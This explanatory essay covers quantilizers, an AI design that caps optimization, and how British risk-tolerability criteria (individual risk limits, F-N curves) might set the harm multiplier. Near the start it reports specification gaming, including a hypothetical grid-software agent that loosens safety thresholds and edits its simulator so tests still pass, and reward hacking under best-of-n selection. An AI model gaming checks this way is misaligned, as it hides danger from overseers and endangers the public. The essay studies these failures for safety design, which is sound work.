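# How Much More Harm Than Humans May an AI Cause? Risk Tolerability Criteria for a Harm Multiplier

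## How a limit on optimization becomes a multiple of human harm

A quantilizer is an artificial intelligence (AI) system designed to limit how hard it optimizes. It starts from the range of things people would do in the same role, keeps the highest-scoring fraction, and picks one at random, whereas an ordinary optimizer takes the single highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in a 2016 paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. The design's main attraction is that it guarantees a limit on average harm. If the system draws from the highest-scoring tenth of human actions, it will on average cause at most ten times the harm people would have caused in its place, and if it draws from the highest-scoring hundredth, at most a hundred times.

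The mathematics behind the guarantee does not determine the multiple, so somebody has to decide whether two, ten or a hundred times human harm is acceptable. Regulators of nuclear plants, chemical works and transport have long had to decide how much risk a useful but dangerous activity may impose, and they have written criteria for doing so. Whether those criteria can be used to choose the multiple depends on what the guarantee covers.

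### Why maximizing an imperfect score is risky

Designers can rarely write down everything they want from a system, so they give it a proxy, which is a score that tracks their wishes in the cases they thought of. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a learning system that maximized its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by driving in a small circle to hit the same boost over and over, and never finished the race. In Taylor's higher-stakes example, a system has the task of making money on the stock market, and its score doesn't include whether it causes a crash.

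A score's errors are not spread evenly across the possible actions. Early in training, a high score usually goes with real quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that strong optimization then pushes the system toward outputs that were rare in the data behind the score, where the score is least reliable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a bound on the resulting loss. If the score is within ε of the true value for every available action, the action with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best one, with one ε for overrating the chosen action and one for underrating the best. Testing cannot establish that the score is this accurate for every action, because it covers only the cases tested. A score can be accurate on average over ordinary behavior and still be very wrong about an action that people take once in a million times,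 and a maximizer will choose that action if the error gives it the highest score.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates the mechanism with a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Its score depends on the number of power outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. This improves its score but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random would do little damage, because even getting a code change accepted takes considerable skill.

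They also prove more generally that, under their assumptions, a score that a very capable maximizer could safely pursue would have to contain an impractical amount of information about the designer's preferences. For the coding agent, they estimate perhaps millions or billions of terabytes. The basic theorem assumes that the agent can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of any other. This is too pessimistic about real preferences, and a second version relaxes the assumption only within clusters of similar outcomes. The theorem is therefore better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how often it would operate. One remedy that Marklund and colleagues discuss is to keep the system's behavior close to a base policy, which a quantilizer does especially strictly.

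### The bound

The design uses a base distribution D, a score and a fraction q. For each action a, D(a) is the probability that a human in the role would take it in the situation at hand. The score ranks the actions, and q, between 0 and 1, sets how selective the system is. The system keeps actions from the best down until their total probability under D reaches q, then draws one at random in proportion to the probability kept for each. (An action that straddles the cut-off keeps only the part of its probability that fits.) At q = 1 the system keeps every action and simply imitates people. As q shrinks toward zero, it approaches a maximizer limited to actions people sometimes take.

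The surviving actions had a total probability of q and must now add up to 1, so each of them becomes 1/q times as likely as before. Write Q(a) for the new probability. For every action,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the cost of action a, in any unit, with the one condition that it is never negative. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

expected cost under Q = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under D.

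The factor 1/q is the harm multiplier, M. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, gives the two standard examples, a ceiling of 10 times the baseline cost for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. The proof doesn't use the value of c, so the designers don't need to be able to list or even recognize the possible harms, as long as they accept the harm that people cause on average.

M is an upper limit on the harm multiplier. The actual multiplier is s/q, where s is the share of all human-caused harm that comes from the best-scoring fraction q of actions. Suppose q is 0.01. If harmful actions score neither better nor worse than others, the top hundredth of actions contains a hundredth of the harm, and the quantilizer causes exactly as much harm as people do. If every harmful action falls outside the top hundredth, it causes none. It causes a hundred times as much only if all the harm comes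 from the top hundredth. This last case is plausible when the score rewards speed or output, because skipping a safety check nearly always saves time and very rarely kills someone.

If only the average harm under D is known, no rule can get a higher expected score than a quantilizer under the same ceiling. If a rule gives some action more than 1/q times its human probability, all the harm might come from that action, and the rule would then break the ceiling. So any rule that guarantees the ceiling must give each action at most 1/q times its human probability. The highest expected score under that cap comes from filling the best action up to its limit, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out, which is quantilization. Taylor's optimality theorem, which Carey restates, also shows that a rule has no ceiling on its expected harm if it gives any probability to an action outside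 the human distribution, because the human average contains no information about that action's harm. Someone who knows more, for instance that a certain group of actions is harmless, can do better than a quantilizer.

The quantilizer's cap applies to each single action, which makes it stricter than the limit developers commonly put on language models. That limit is a training penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a base model, which is an average of the logarithm of Q(a)/D(a). Because the penalty applies to an average, a system can still make one rare action far more likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of ln 100, about 4.6, and can take an action that people take once in 10 million decisions at most once in 100,000. Another rule with exactly the same divergence could take that action roughly one time in three.

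### Conditions on the hidden cost

The requirement that cost is never negative looks harmless, and it is where the guarantee most easily breaks. Carey splits true performance into the explicit score and a hidden remainder that the designers left out. The remainder may be a loss or a benefit. Suppose the average hidden loss under human behavior, net of hidden benefits, is at most k, and no action has a hidden benefit larger than b. Then the hidden loss under the quantilizer is at most

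k/q + b(1 − q)/q.

When b = 0, this reduces to the simple bound. When b is above zero, the ceiling is higher, because benefits cancel some of the harm in the human average, and a quantilizer may keep the harmful actions while dropping the beneficial ones. Suppose operators' unrecorded habits cause 1 death a year and prevent 0.9. At q = 0.1 the ceiling is 10 deaths a year, not the 1 a year that comes from applying the simple bound to the net loss of 0.1. Carey shows that if hidden benefits and hidden losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation has a ceiling. If the losses are limited but the benefits are not, quantilizing has a worse guarantee than either imitating people or maximizing the score.

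Carey's theorem requires the hidden cost of each action to be bounded below, although a comment under the essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says it must be bounded above. A single action's cost can be arbitrarily large as long as the human average is finite, so the guarantee extends to catastrophes. A count of deaths meets the condition because it can't be negative, provided it is a gross count that doesn't subtract lives saved elsewhere.

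A working machine can depart from the theorem in two ways. First, the bound holds for exact draws from Q, but the quantilizers in Carey's experiments were neural networks trained to imitate the best-scoring demonstrations, which only approximates Q. Second, someone has to supply D. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a generative model on human behavior, which would make the ceiling a multiple of the harm in the model's version of that behavior. If the model gives a disastrous action five times its human probability, the ceiling for that action becomes 5/q times the human probability. How well anyone can know the human baseline is a separate and large question.

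### What a smaller q buys

The simplest way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw about 1/q actions from D and return the one with the best score. Engineers call this best-of-n sampling. The same cap applies, with M = n, because the system can return only an action it drew, and the probability that n draws include a given action a is at most n × D(a). *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the method's ability to find a rare exploit depends on the exploit's probability in the base distribution and on the number of draws. If people would find an exploit once in a million tries, 100 draws would find it about once in 10,000 runs, and a million draws would find it more than half the time.

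More selection raises the score but weakens the guarantee. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying model to exactly the extent that it is more powerful. A hundred draws give log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of selection, and each further bit doubles both the computation and the ceiling on harm.

A higher score also doesn't always mean better work. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare best-of-n to an auction won by the bidder who most overestimated the prize. The more candidates the system compares, the more likely it is that the top one ranks first because of an error in the score. They prove that, for best-of-n and related methods, as selection gets stricter, true quality either moves in one direction or changes direction once. In the troublesome case, it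 rises and then falls. Past that turning point, a smaller q both loosens the guarantee and lowers quality.

Carey's experiments also gave mixed results. He compared quantilizers with pure imitation and with a trained maximizer on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately misleading score. The quantilizers beat the maximizer on all three. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer also clearly outperformed imitation at moving a one-legged robot, where the demonstrations came from 3,835 recorded runs, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on a car-driving task and in a pinball game. Pinball was the only task in which the theorem's condition on hidden benefits held. The gain from a small q therefore has to be shown case by case, even though a small q is certain to raise the ceiling on harm.

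### Every severity at once

A site that kills one person a year and a site that kills a thousand people once in a thousand years have the same expected deaths per year, but most people would not regard them as equally dangerous. For that reason, regulators often use an F-N curve, which plots F(N), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N.

The bound carries over to the whole curve, because the choice of cost was free. Let the cost of an action be the probability that it causes an accident with N or more deaths. A probability is never negative, so the condition holds, and the chance of such an accident per decision rises by a factor of at most 1/q. Multiply by the number of decisions in a year:

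F(N) under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × F(N) under human operators, for every N.

The argument gives the same factor for every N from 1 to 1,000, so on the logarithmic scales that engineers use for these plots, the worst case is the human curve moved up by a fixed distance. Limiting the frequency at every N is much stronger than limiting the average, which would allow a system to offset one enormous accident by preventing many small ones. Regulators who use F-N curves commonly draw a criterion line on the plot and treat anything above it as intolerable, so the distance from the human curve up to that line determines the largest acceptable M.

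### The standard case

An invented hazardous site, the standard case, puts numbers on all this. Its human operators make 10,000 consequential decisions a year, and 10,000 people live nearby. The frequency of accidents with N or more deaths is

F(N) = 0.001/N per year for N up to 1,000, and zero beyond.

A fatal accident of any size therefore happens on average once in 1,000 years, or once in 10 million decisions. The expected number of deaths per year is the sum of F(N) over all N, which is 0.001 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.0075. With 10,000 residents, the average individual risk (the yearly chance that a given person dies because of the site) is about 7.5 in 10 million. Accidents that kill 100 people or more make up 1% of fatal accidents but about 44% of expected deaths.

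A quantilizer now takes over the same decisions, with the human operators' behavior as its base distribution. The ceilings follow by multiplication.

| | Human operators | Ceiling at q = 0.1 (M = 10) | Ceiling at q = 0.01 (M = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 0.0075 | 0.075 | 0.75 |
| Average individual risk per year | 7.5 in 10 million | 7.5 in 1 million | 7.5 in 100,000 |
| Accident with 1 or more deaths | once in 1,000 years | once in 100 years | once in 10 years |
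| Accident with 100 or more deaths | once in 100,000 years | once in 10,000 years | once in 1,000 years |
| Accident with 1,000 deaths | once in 1 million years | once in 100,000 years | once in 10,000 years |

The site could reach these ceilings. Only one in 10 million of the operators' decisions is fatal, so all the fatal ones would fit in the best-scoring hundredth if they happened to score high enough. Above 1,000 deaths, the ceiling is zero because it is a multiple of the human rate, which is zero.

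The table assumes that each harm results from a single decision and that the same situations arise as often as they did under human operators. The risks of the 10,000 decisions then add up, so the yearly total rises by no more than the risk of each decision does. But if an accident requires two decisions, such as disabling an alarm and later overfilling a tank, the quantilizer may make each of them 1/q times as likely, and the pair can become (1/q)² times as likely. If an accident requires k decisions selected by the quantilizer, the ceiling is (1/q)^k, which is 10,000 times the human rate at q = 0.01 and k = 2. To hold the ceiling at 10 with k = 2, the quantilizer would have to keep the best 32% of actions instead of the best 10%. Engineers design hazardous plants so that no single mistake is enough to kill, which makes k = 1 an optimistic assumption. MIRI's summary also lists repeated decisions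 among the settings in which Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) derives the same kind of growth for robots and tests how close a system comes to the bound. If a new policy never makes any action more than α times as likely as a safe base policy does, then over T steps the chance of a safety violation is at most α^T times the base policy's. In simulation, a robot had to reach a goal within 21 steps without entering a hazard, and the base policy's violation rate was at most 0.9%. At an α of only about 1.25, the bound reached 100% and became useless, while the violation rate estimated from 1,000 test runs stayed near 2.5%. For a policy trained under the constraint, the estimated rate was still near 2.5% at α = 100, but for one trained beforehand without regard for the hazard, it rose steeply at the larger values of α.

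One way to restore a single factor of 1/q is to treat a whole year's decisions as one action and quantilize over complete plans. Carey does something similar in his multi-step tasks, where the action is an entire policy. The guarantee then covers every combination of decisions within the year, but performance suffers because, at q = 0.01, the same 6.6 bits of selection as before are spread over 10,000 decisions.

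## What makes a risk tolerable, and the limits on risk to one person

At a multiplier of 10, the site in the standard case could expose the average resident to a yearly risk of death as high as 7.5 in 1 million. The quantilizer's guarantee does not determine whether that is too much. British safety regulators judge such risks with a framework that distinguishes accepting a risk from tolerating it. People accept a risk when they are willing to take it more or less as it is. They tolerate a risk when they live with it for a benefit, on the understanding that someone is controlling it and will keep trying to reduce it.

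The framework began with a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the east coast of England. In his 1986 report on the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public should have to tolerate from nuclear stations. Many experts thought that the figures were too uncertain for the public to grasp and that discussing them openly would only provoke objections. HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992, after public comment and a second inquiry, led by Michael Barnes, into a proposed station at Hinkley Point. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the framework to every industry the regulator oversees.

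HSE sorts risks into three regions. An unacceptable risk rules out an activity, whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue, such as emergency services saving lives. An activity with a tolerable risk may go ahead as long as the operator assesses the risk properly, reviews it periodically and keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Broadly acceptable risks are so low that people treat similar ones as trivial in daily life. Regulators do not usually press for further reductions in these risks, but the operator still has a legal duty to take any reasonably practicable precaution.

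### Three kinds of criterion

According to HSE, regulators build their criteria from three pure kinds, based on equity, utility and technology. Each would lead to a different way of choosing a multiplier.

An equity-based criterion starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, this usually means a limit on the risk to any one person, which no benefit to others can justify exceeding. For a quantilizer, the criterion would cap M at a level that depends on how much risk the most exposed person already bears under human operators. HSE reports the objection that such criteria often lead analysts to base decisions on worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality. The objection has some force here, because the quantilizer's guarantee is already a worst case, and a regulator who checks it against the risk to the most exposed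 person adds a second layer of caution.

A utility-based criterion compares the benefit of a safety measure with what is lost by adopting it. Here the measure is a less selective system, and the loss is the useful work it no longer does. In the standard case, lowering M from 20 to 10 prevents up to 0.075 expected deaths a year. The operator must make the change if preventing those deaths is worth more than the lost work, and a regulator may weight the comparison in favor of safety. But the criterion sets no upper bound on M. If the work were valuable enough, an M of 1,000 would be allowed, even if most of the extra risk fell on a few households. HSE objects that society regards some risks as unacceptable because the harm is too likely, or because it is too extreme even if unlikely.

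A technology-based criterion requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances. If developers know how to get the same work done at M = 2, a system with M = 10 fails the criterion, however small the risk. HSE gives the counterexample of a furniture factory that would have to be as clean as a factory making medicines. Similarly, a quantilizer that assigns meeting rooms would need the same safeguards as one that runs a chemical plant.

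HSE's framework combines all three. Equity determines the boundary of the unacceptable region, utility is the main criterion below it, and technology-based standards of good practice apply throughout. A limit on individual risk belongs to the equity part, so it gives the largest M a regulator could allow. The operator may still have to keep M well below that maximum.

### Turning a limit into a multiplier

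A multiple alone cannot show which region a risk is in. Suppose people's mistakes in some office job give each member of the public a 1 in 10 billion chance of dying each year. A system that multiplied this risk by 1,000 would raise it to 1 in 10 million, which is HSE's figure for death by lightning. Now suppose a chemical plant's neighbors already face a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, which is the most HSE thinks the public should tolerate. A system that doubled this risk would put it in the unacceptable region.

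What has to stay within the limit is the multiplied risk:

M × baseline risk ≤ limit, so the largest permitted M = limit / baseline risk.

The division is meaningful only if the limit and the baseline use the same unit, the same population and the same period.

Even deaths are not always the same unit. HSE notes that a death caused by radiation is usually from a cancer that develops decades after exposure and shortens life by about 15 years, whereas a fatal accident typically shortens it by about 35. One adjustment is to count a radiation death as 15/35, or about 0.43, of an accidental death. If an analyst applied that weight to the baseline but not to the limit, the permitted M would more than double.

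The choice of population matters even more. HSE's example is hang-gliding, where a national average risk of 1 in 20 million does not measure the danger to people who hang-glide. The operator of the standard site could exploit the same effect by averaging the risk over 100,000 people in the surrounding county, most of them too far away to be hurt. The baseline would fall to a tenth and the permitted M would rise tenfold, although nobody would be safer. Barnes had suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year on the average risk to a plant's workers. HSE declined to make it a standard because the average depends on whether the operator counts temporary staff, contractors and people who do not work with radiation.

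British risk limits are mostly yearly, while many American ones cover a lifetime or a working life. Someone who runs a 1 in 1,000 risk every year for 45 years has about a 4.4% chance of dying from it, so a limit of 1 in 1,000 per year allows roughly 45 times as much risk as the same limit per working life. Dividing a yearly limit by a quantilizer's accident rate per decision gives a meaningless M, because the limit applies to a particular person's death over a year, while the rate applies to a single decision and an accident that might kill anyone. For example, the standard site has one fatal accident in 10 million decisions, so dividing the public limit of 1 in 10,000 per year by that rate would give an M of 1,000.

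### The limits and where they came from

HSE usually calculates individual risk (a given person's yearly chance of death) for a hypothetical person in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as a child who is always in the house nearest a nuclear site. This prevents an operator from claiming a low risk by replacing its workers every few months so that nobody is exposed for long.

HSE draws the line between tolerable and unacceptable risk at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers. It chose this figure because it was about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced more. For the public, HSE judged that the limit had to be at least ten times stricter and chose 1 in 10,000 a year, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The boundary of the broadly acceptable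 region is 1 in a million a year for both workers and the public. That is about the risk of electrocution at home, and HSE argued that people don't change their behavior because of a risk this small if there is some benefit and someone is taking proper precautions.

HSE based these numbers on risks that people already tolerated, not on a moral theory. The factor of ten between workers and the public is a judgment. HSE describes the numbers as guidelines to interpret with common sense.

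Most British industries are also much safer than the limits require. In 1999–2000, a construction worker's yearly risk of death at work was about 1 in 21,000. In the second half of the 1990s, gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide killed about 1 in 1.5 million members of the public each year, which is close to the baseline risk in the standard case. HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite", partly because it derived them for the activities that are hardest to control. A site whose risk reached the upper limit would therefore be far more dangerous than the sites regulators are used to.

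New projects often face a stricter figure. Barnes wanted the risk to any member of the public from the Hinkley Point station to be no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for any large industrial plant but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, since modern designs could broadly achieve it. HSE also advises local planners against most new housing near a hazardous chemical plant where the risk would exceed 1 in 100,000, because refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs much less than modifying a plant that already has neighbors. An operator that hands an old site's decisions to an AI system is making a new choice about an existing hazard, so there is a case for either figure. The choice is usually reversible, which favors the stricter one.

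American agencies use a wider range of numbers. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) collects several of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goal for the average person living near a reactor works out to a 1 in 2 million chance a year of prompt death from an accident. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency must consider tighter emission standards if an industry's carcinogenic pollutant gives the most exposed person more than a 1 in a million risk of cancer over a lifetime, or roughly 1 in 70 million a year. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration leaves a workplace carcinogen unregulated if the risk over a working life is substantially below 1 in 1,000, or about 1 in 45,000 a year. The last two figures mark where an agency starts to consider new rules, so they are closer in purpose to the British boundary for broadly acceptable risk than to the limits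 on what people should have to tolerate.

### The standard case

The average resident's baseline risk is 7.49 in 10 million a year before rounding. The table divides each yearly limit by this risk, and also by the risk to a resident who lives close to the site, which is ten times as high.

| Yearly limit on individual risk | Largest M, average resident | Largest M, most exposed resident |
|---|---|---|
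| 1 in 10,000 (British limit for the public) | 134 | 13 |
| 1 in 100,000 (British benchmark for new nuclear stations) | 13 | 1.3 |
| 1 in a million (broadly acceptable) | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 2 million (American goal for people near reactors) | 0.67 | does not apply |

The British limits protect each member of the public, so the right-hand column is the relevant one, and the public limit permits an M of about 13. The figure of 134 would be correct only if all 10,000 residents shared the risk equally. With an M of 13, the quantilizer draws from the best-scoring 7.5% of human actions, or from the best 27% if each fatal accident requires two of its decisions.

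Some entries are below 1, which means the human operators already exceed the limit. In those cases no quantilizer can guarantee staying within it, because even exact imitation gives M = 1. The operator would first have to make the site safer, for example by improving containment or storing less of the dangerous material.

Finding the most exposed person takes some care, because individual risk depends on how many people share the exposure. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, calculate it as the number of deaths in an accident times the accident's frequency, divided by the number of people who share the exposure. They describe an accident that would kill six operators and four maintenance technicians at a site with 30 operators, who work in shifts, and eight technicians. If the accident happens, an operator has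 a 6 in 30 chance of dying and a technician has a 4 in 8 chance, so the accident is two and a half times as dangerous to a technician. The technicians' risk would therefore determine M, at least if this were the only hazard on the site.

### How much of the limit one source may use

Regulators and some practitioners disagree about what the limit covers. Stanley and colleagues define individual risk as a person's total risk of death from everything that might kill them, at work and at home. On that reading, no single source may account for the whole limit. Analysts in the chemical industry commonly allow one accident scenario a tenth of the limit, roughly assuming that a site has ten comparable scenarios. Using a tenth of the public limit would lower M for the most exposed resident from 13 to 1.3.

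HSE defined the public limit differently, as the most risk that anyone should tolerate from any single large plant. This is easier to defend for the public, because ordinary traffic alone, at about 1 in 10,000 a year, would use up a limit that covered all hazards together. The allowance of a tenth makes more sense for an analyst studying one scenario among many on the same site. The figures in the standard case already cover all of the operators' consequential decisions, so dividing by ten again would count the same caution twice.

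Other sources still matter if the same people are exposed to several of them. Equipment can fail without anyone making a bad decision, and a resident may live near more than one plant. If those risks have to fit under the same limit, the formula becomes

largest permitted M = (limit − risk from other sources) / baseline risk.

Suppose equipment failures and a neighboring plant give the most exposed resident a risk of 4 in 100,000 a year. This leaves 6 in 100,000 for the quantilizer's decisions, so M falls from 13 to 8.

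*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a report by Britain's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, describes a formal version of this division in radiation protection. British law limits a member of the public to 1 millisievert (a unit of radiation dose) a year, but health authorities recommend planning for no more than 0.3 from any single source. Applying the same three-tenths share to the public limit on individual risk would give an M of 40 for the average resident of the standard case and 4 for the most exposed. The right share depends on how many other sources there are, so somebody has to count them. As AI systems take over decisions in transport, medicine and power supply as well, the same person will be exposed to more of them, and the share of the limit that each can safely use will shrink.

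### The number of people exposed

Individual risk does not depend on how many people bear it. In the standard case, the average resident's risk would reach the public limit at M = 134. Accidents at the site would then kill one person a year on average. A fatal accident would happen about every seven and a half years instead of every thousand, and one with 100 or more deaths about every 750 years. If a million people lived nearby at the same individual risk, the average toll would be 100 deaths a year, and the site would still meet the limit. HSE conceded in 1992 that the risk to an individual is not an adequate measure of the total risk.

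The limit on risk to one person is a guarantee to each person, so its level should not depend on how many other people are exposed. According to Stanley and colleagues, engineers in industry often make the mistake of tightening the limit as the number of people grows. They reason that if one person may bear a risk of 1 in 100,000, ten people may each bear only 1 in a million. A limit on total risk cannot replace the individual limit either, because it would let an operator concentrate nearly all the risk on one street as long as the total stayed low.

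So there are good reasons to keep the individual limit, but meeting it is not enough to justify an M of 134, or even of 13. HSE also requires operators to consider societal concerns, and says these often matter more in deciding whether a risk is unacceptable. For a site where one accident could kill 1,000 people, the stricter test is probably a criterion line on an F-N curve.

### The moral case against fixed cut-offs

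A different objection applies to any fixed number, and especially to the idea that a risk below 1 in a million hardly matters. American lawyers call such a threshold *de minimis*, from a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Adler defines the term broadly, as any rule that makes a decision depend on whether the probability of some outcome is above or below a low threshold. He argues that no major moral theory supports such thresholds for an ideal decision-maker, one who is fully rational and sincerely wants to do what the theory requires.

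His main argument concerns theories that judge a policy by its expected effect on people's welfare. Let p be the probability that a policy leads to some harm. The value of the policy is then

p × (expected welfare if the harm happens) + (1 − p) × (expected welfare if it does not).

As p shrinks, the harm counts for proportionately less, but it does not suddenly stop counting at any value of p. In the standard case, raising M from 1.3 to 1.4 pushes the average resident's risk above 1 in a million and adds at most 0.00075 expected deaths a year. Raising M from 100 to 100.1 adds the same number. An ideal decision-maker would treat the two increases alike if the benefits were the same. Adler finds that theories that prioritize health over other kinds of welfare have the same structure, and that rights-based theories do not support thresholds either.

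Small risks also add up. If each of 60 million people bears a risk of 1 in a million a year from one kind of AI system, about 60 of them die from it every year. If each person is exposed to 100 such systems, that person's total risk reaches the public limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, although the risk from each system is within the broadly acceptable region.

The best reply is that real regulators have limited time and reasoning power. A threshold lets them set aside thousands of small risks and concentrate on the few large ones, which may save more lives than weighing every risk exactly. Adler accepts that this could justify some thresholds. But he objects that nobody has worked out how much accuracy to give up for how much saved effort, so there is no principled way to prefer 1 in a million to, for example, 1 in 100,000. Another defense is that officials do not always follow moral rules faithfully,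 and a sharp line is easier to enforce than a vague duty. Adler doubts that it is much easier, because experts can dispute the estimate that puts a risk above or below the line. This doubt is especially serious for a quantilizer, whose baseline may be one fatal mistake in 10 million decisions.

On paper, the British boundary avoids much of the objection. The operator's duty to reduce risk continues below 1 in a million, and the boundary is mainly a guide to where inspectors should spend their time, which is the use most compatible with Adler's argument. The upper limits are harder to defend as a way to save time, since a regulator who is about to ban an activity has good reason to study it closely. They rest instead on the idea that nobody should have to bear more than a certain risk for other people's benefit. Someone who rejects that idea will see little difference between a risk just above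 1 in 10,000 and one just below it.

The Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* found that inspectors and companies in the nuclear industry treat the lower boundary as a target to reach, at considerable expense and with no meaningful gain in safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE, intended it as a guide to when its inspectors could stop asking questions. ONR assumes that the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to dose, by 5% per sievert, however small the dose. On that assumption, the boundary of 1 in a million a year corresponds to an annual dose of 0.02 millisieverts, a quarter of the dose from one transatlantic flight.

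The Taskforce also notes that the average person in Britain receives 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural and medical sources, which is more than 100 times ONR's figure of 0.02. By ONR's own assumption, that dose carries a yearly risk of about 1.35 in 10,000, which is above the limit for the public. The comparison shows how small ONR's figure is, but it isn't a reason for people to tolerate more radiation from a power station, because nobody imposes natural radiation on them and medical radiation usually benefits the person who receives it.

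The Taskforce recommended that the government itself define tolerable risk for the nuclear industry, and that regulators treat risks at or below the broadly acceptable level as low enough unless there are compelling reasons not to. This would bring the British boundary closer to the kind of threshold Adler criticizes. In March 2026, the UK government agreed to write the definition with the help of an expert panel, and a minister promised Parliament that clarifying the rules would not reduce protection for workers or the public. Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reports that the clarified risk definitions were more than 90 days late by the end of September. ONR is also revising the principles its inspectors use and expects to publish the final version in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape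 new regulatory principles for future UK nuclear* (2026). If the broadly acceptable level moved from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, the M it permits in the standard case would rise from 1.3 to 13 for the average resident, and from 0.13 to 1.3 for the most exposed.

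## Limits on accidents that kill many people

Each shopper at a supermarket near a chemical plant faces very little risk from the plant, because nobody stays long. But the shop is full for most of the day, so a bad enough leak would kill many people. HSE used this example in 1992 to explain why it considers societal risk, the combined risk to everyone exposed from events that kill many people at once. *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment for land use* (O'Donnell, 2009) defines it more exactly as the relationship between the frequency of accidents and the number of people in a given population who suffer a specified level of harm. A single figure such as 1 in 10,000 a year cannot limit a relationship, so regulators plot the relationship as an F-N curve and set a criterion line for it.

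### Building an F-N curve

An analyst starts with a list of possible accidents, each with a frequency and a death toll. Suppose a small site, separate from the standard case, has four such accidents. The analyst adds their frequencies one at a time, from the deadliest accident to the least deadly. The running total down to a death toll of N is F(N).

| Accident | Deaths | Frequency per year | Frequency of an accident at least this deadly |
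|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic cloud | 300 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 (once in 100,000 years) |
| Explosion | 50 | 0.00004 | 0.00005 (once in 20,000 years) |
| Fire | 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0005 (once in 2,000 years) |
| Pipe leak | 2 | 0.0015 | 0.002 (once in 500 years) |

F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Analysts count "N or more" deaths because the frequency of exactly 137 deaths would depend mostly on how finely they had divided up the accidents. The plot falls in steps, with F(N) at 0.002 when N is 1 or 2, 0.0005 from 3 to 10, 0.00005 from 11 to 50, 0.00001 from 51 to 300, and zero after that. Adding up F(N) over every N gives 0.0125 expected deaths per year.

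Real lists are longer. A British study described in Williamson (1992), *Risks from the Transport of Explosives*, combined 28 sections of road with 11 sizes of load to get 308 pairs of frequency and death toll. Explosives in transit had caused only one fatal accident in the previous 40 years, so the analysts had to build much of the curve from models. They used the effects of twelve V2 rocket attacks during the Second World War to estimate how far away a blast would kill people. Where accidents are common enough, analysts can use accident records, as HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* did for road, rail and air accidents between 1967 and 2001. The standard case, with one fatal accident in 1,000 years, would need models.

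The curve leaves out any accident that is missing from the list. *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong* (Hung and Lee, 2020) describes a dispute over a fuel depot for the city's airport. The depot's risk assessment mentioned the sudden loss of a full tank but left it out of the calculations as extremely unlikely. A nearby steel mill challenged the approval, and in 2006 Hong Kong's highest court quashed the permit. Omitting an accident is more serious under a quantilizer, because the accident's real frequency can rise by the full factor of M while its calculated frequency stays at zero for any M.

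### From reactors to national criteria

The idea of judging accidents against a line on a graph goes back to the nuclear industry. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, proposed plotting the frequency of possible reactor accidents against the amount of radioactive iodine they would release. A boundary on the plot separated tolerable accidents from intolerable ones, and accidents with larger releases had to be rarer to be tolerable. Later criteria used the same kind of boundary but measured accidents by the number of deaths instead of the size of the release.

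Britain based its limit on a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a cluster of hazardous installations stood next to a large population. Parliament discussed official reports on the danger, and ministers judged the risk that remained after improvements to be just tolerable. A government advisory committee on dangerous substances then used that judgment to set a limit for hazards in transport and ports. In 1992, HSE stated the limit as one accident killing 500 people every 5,000 years.

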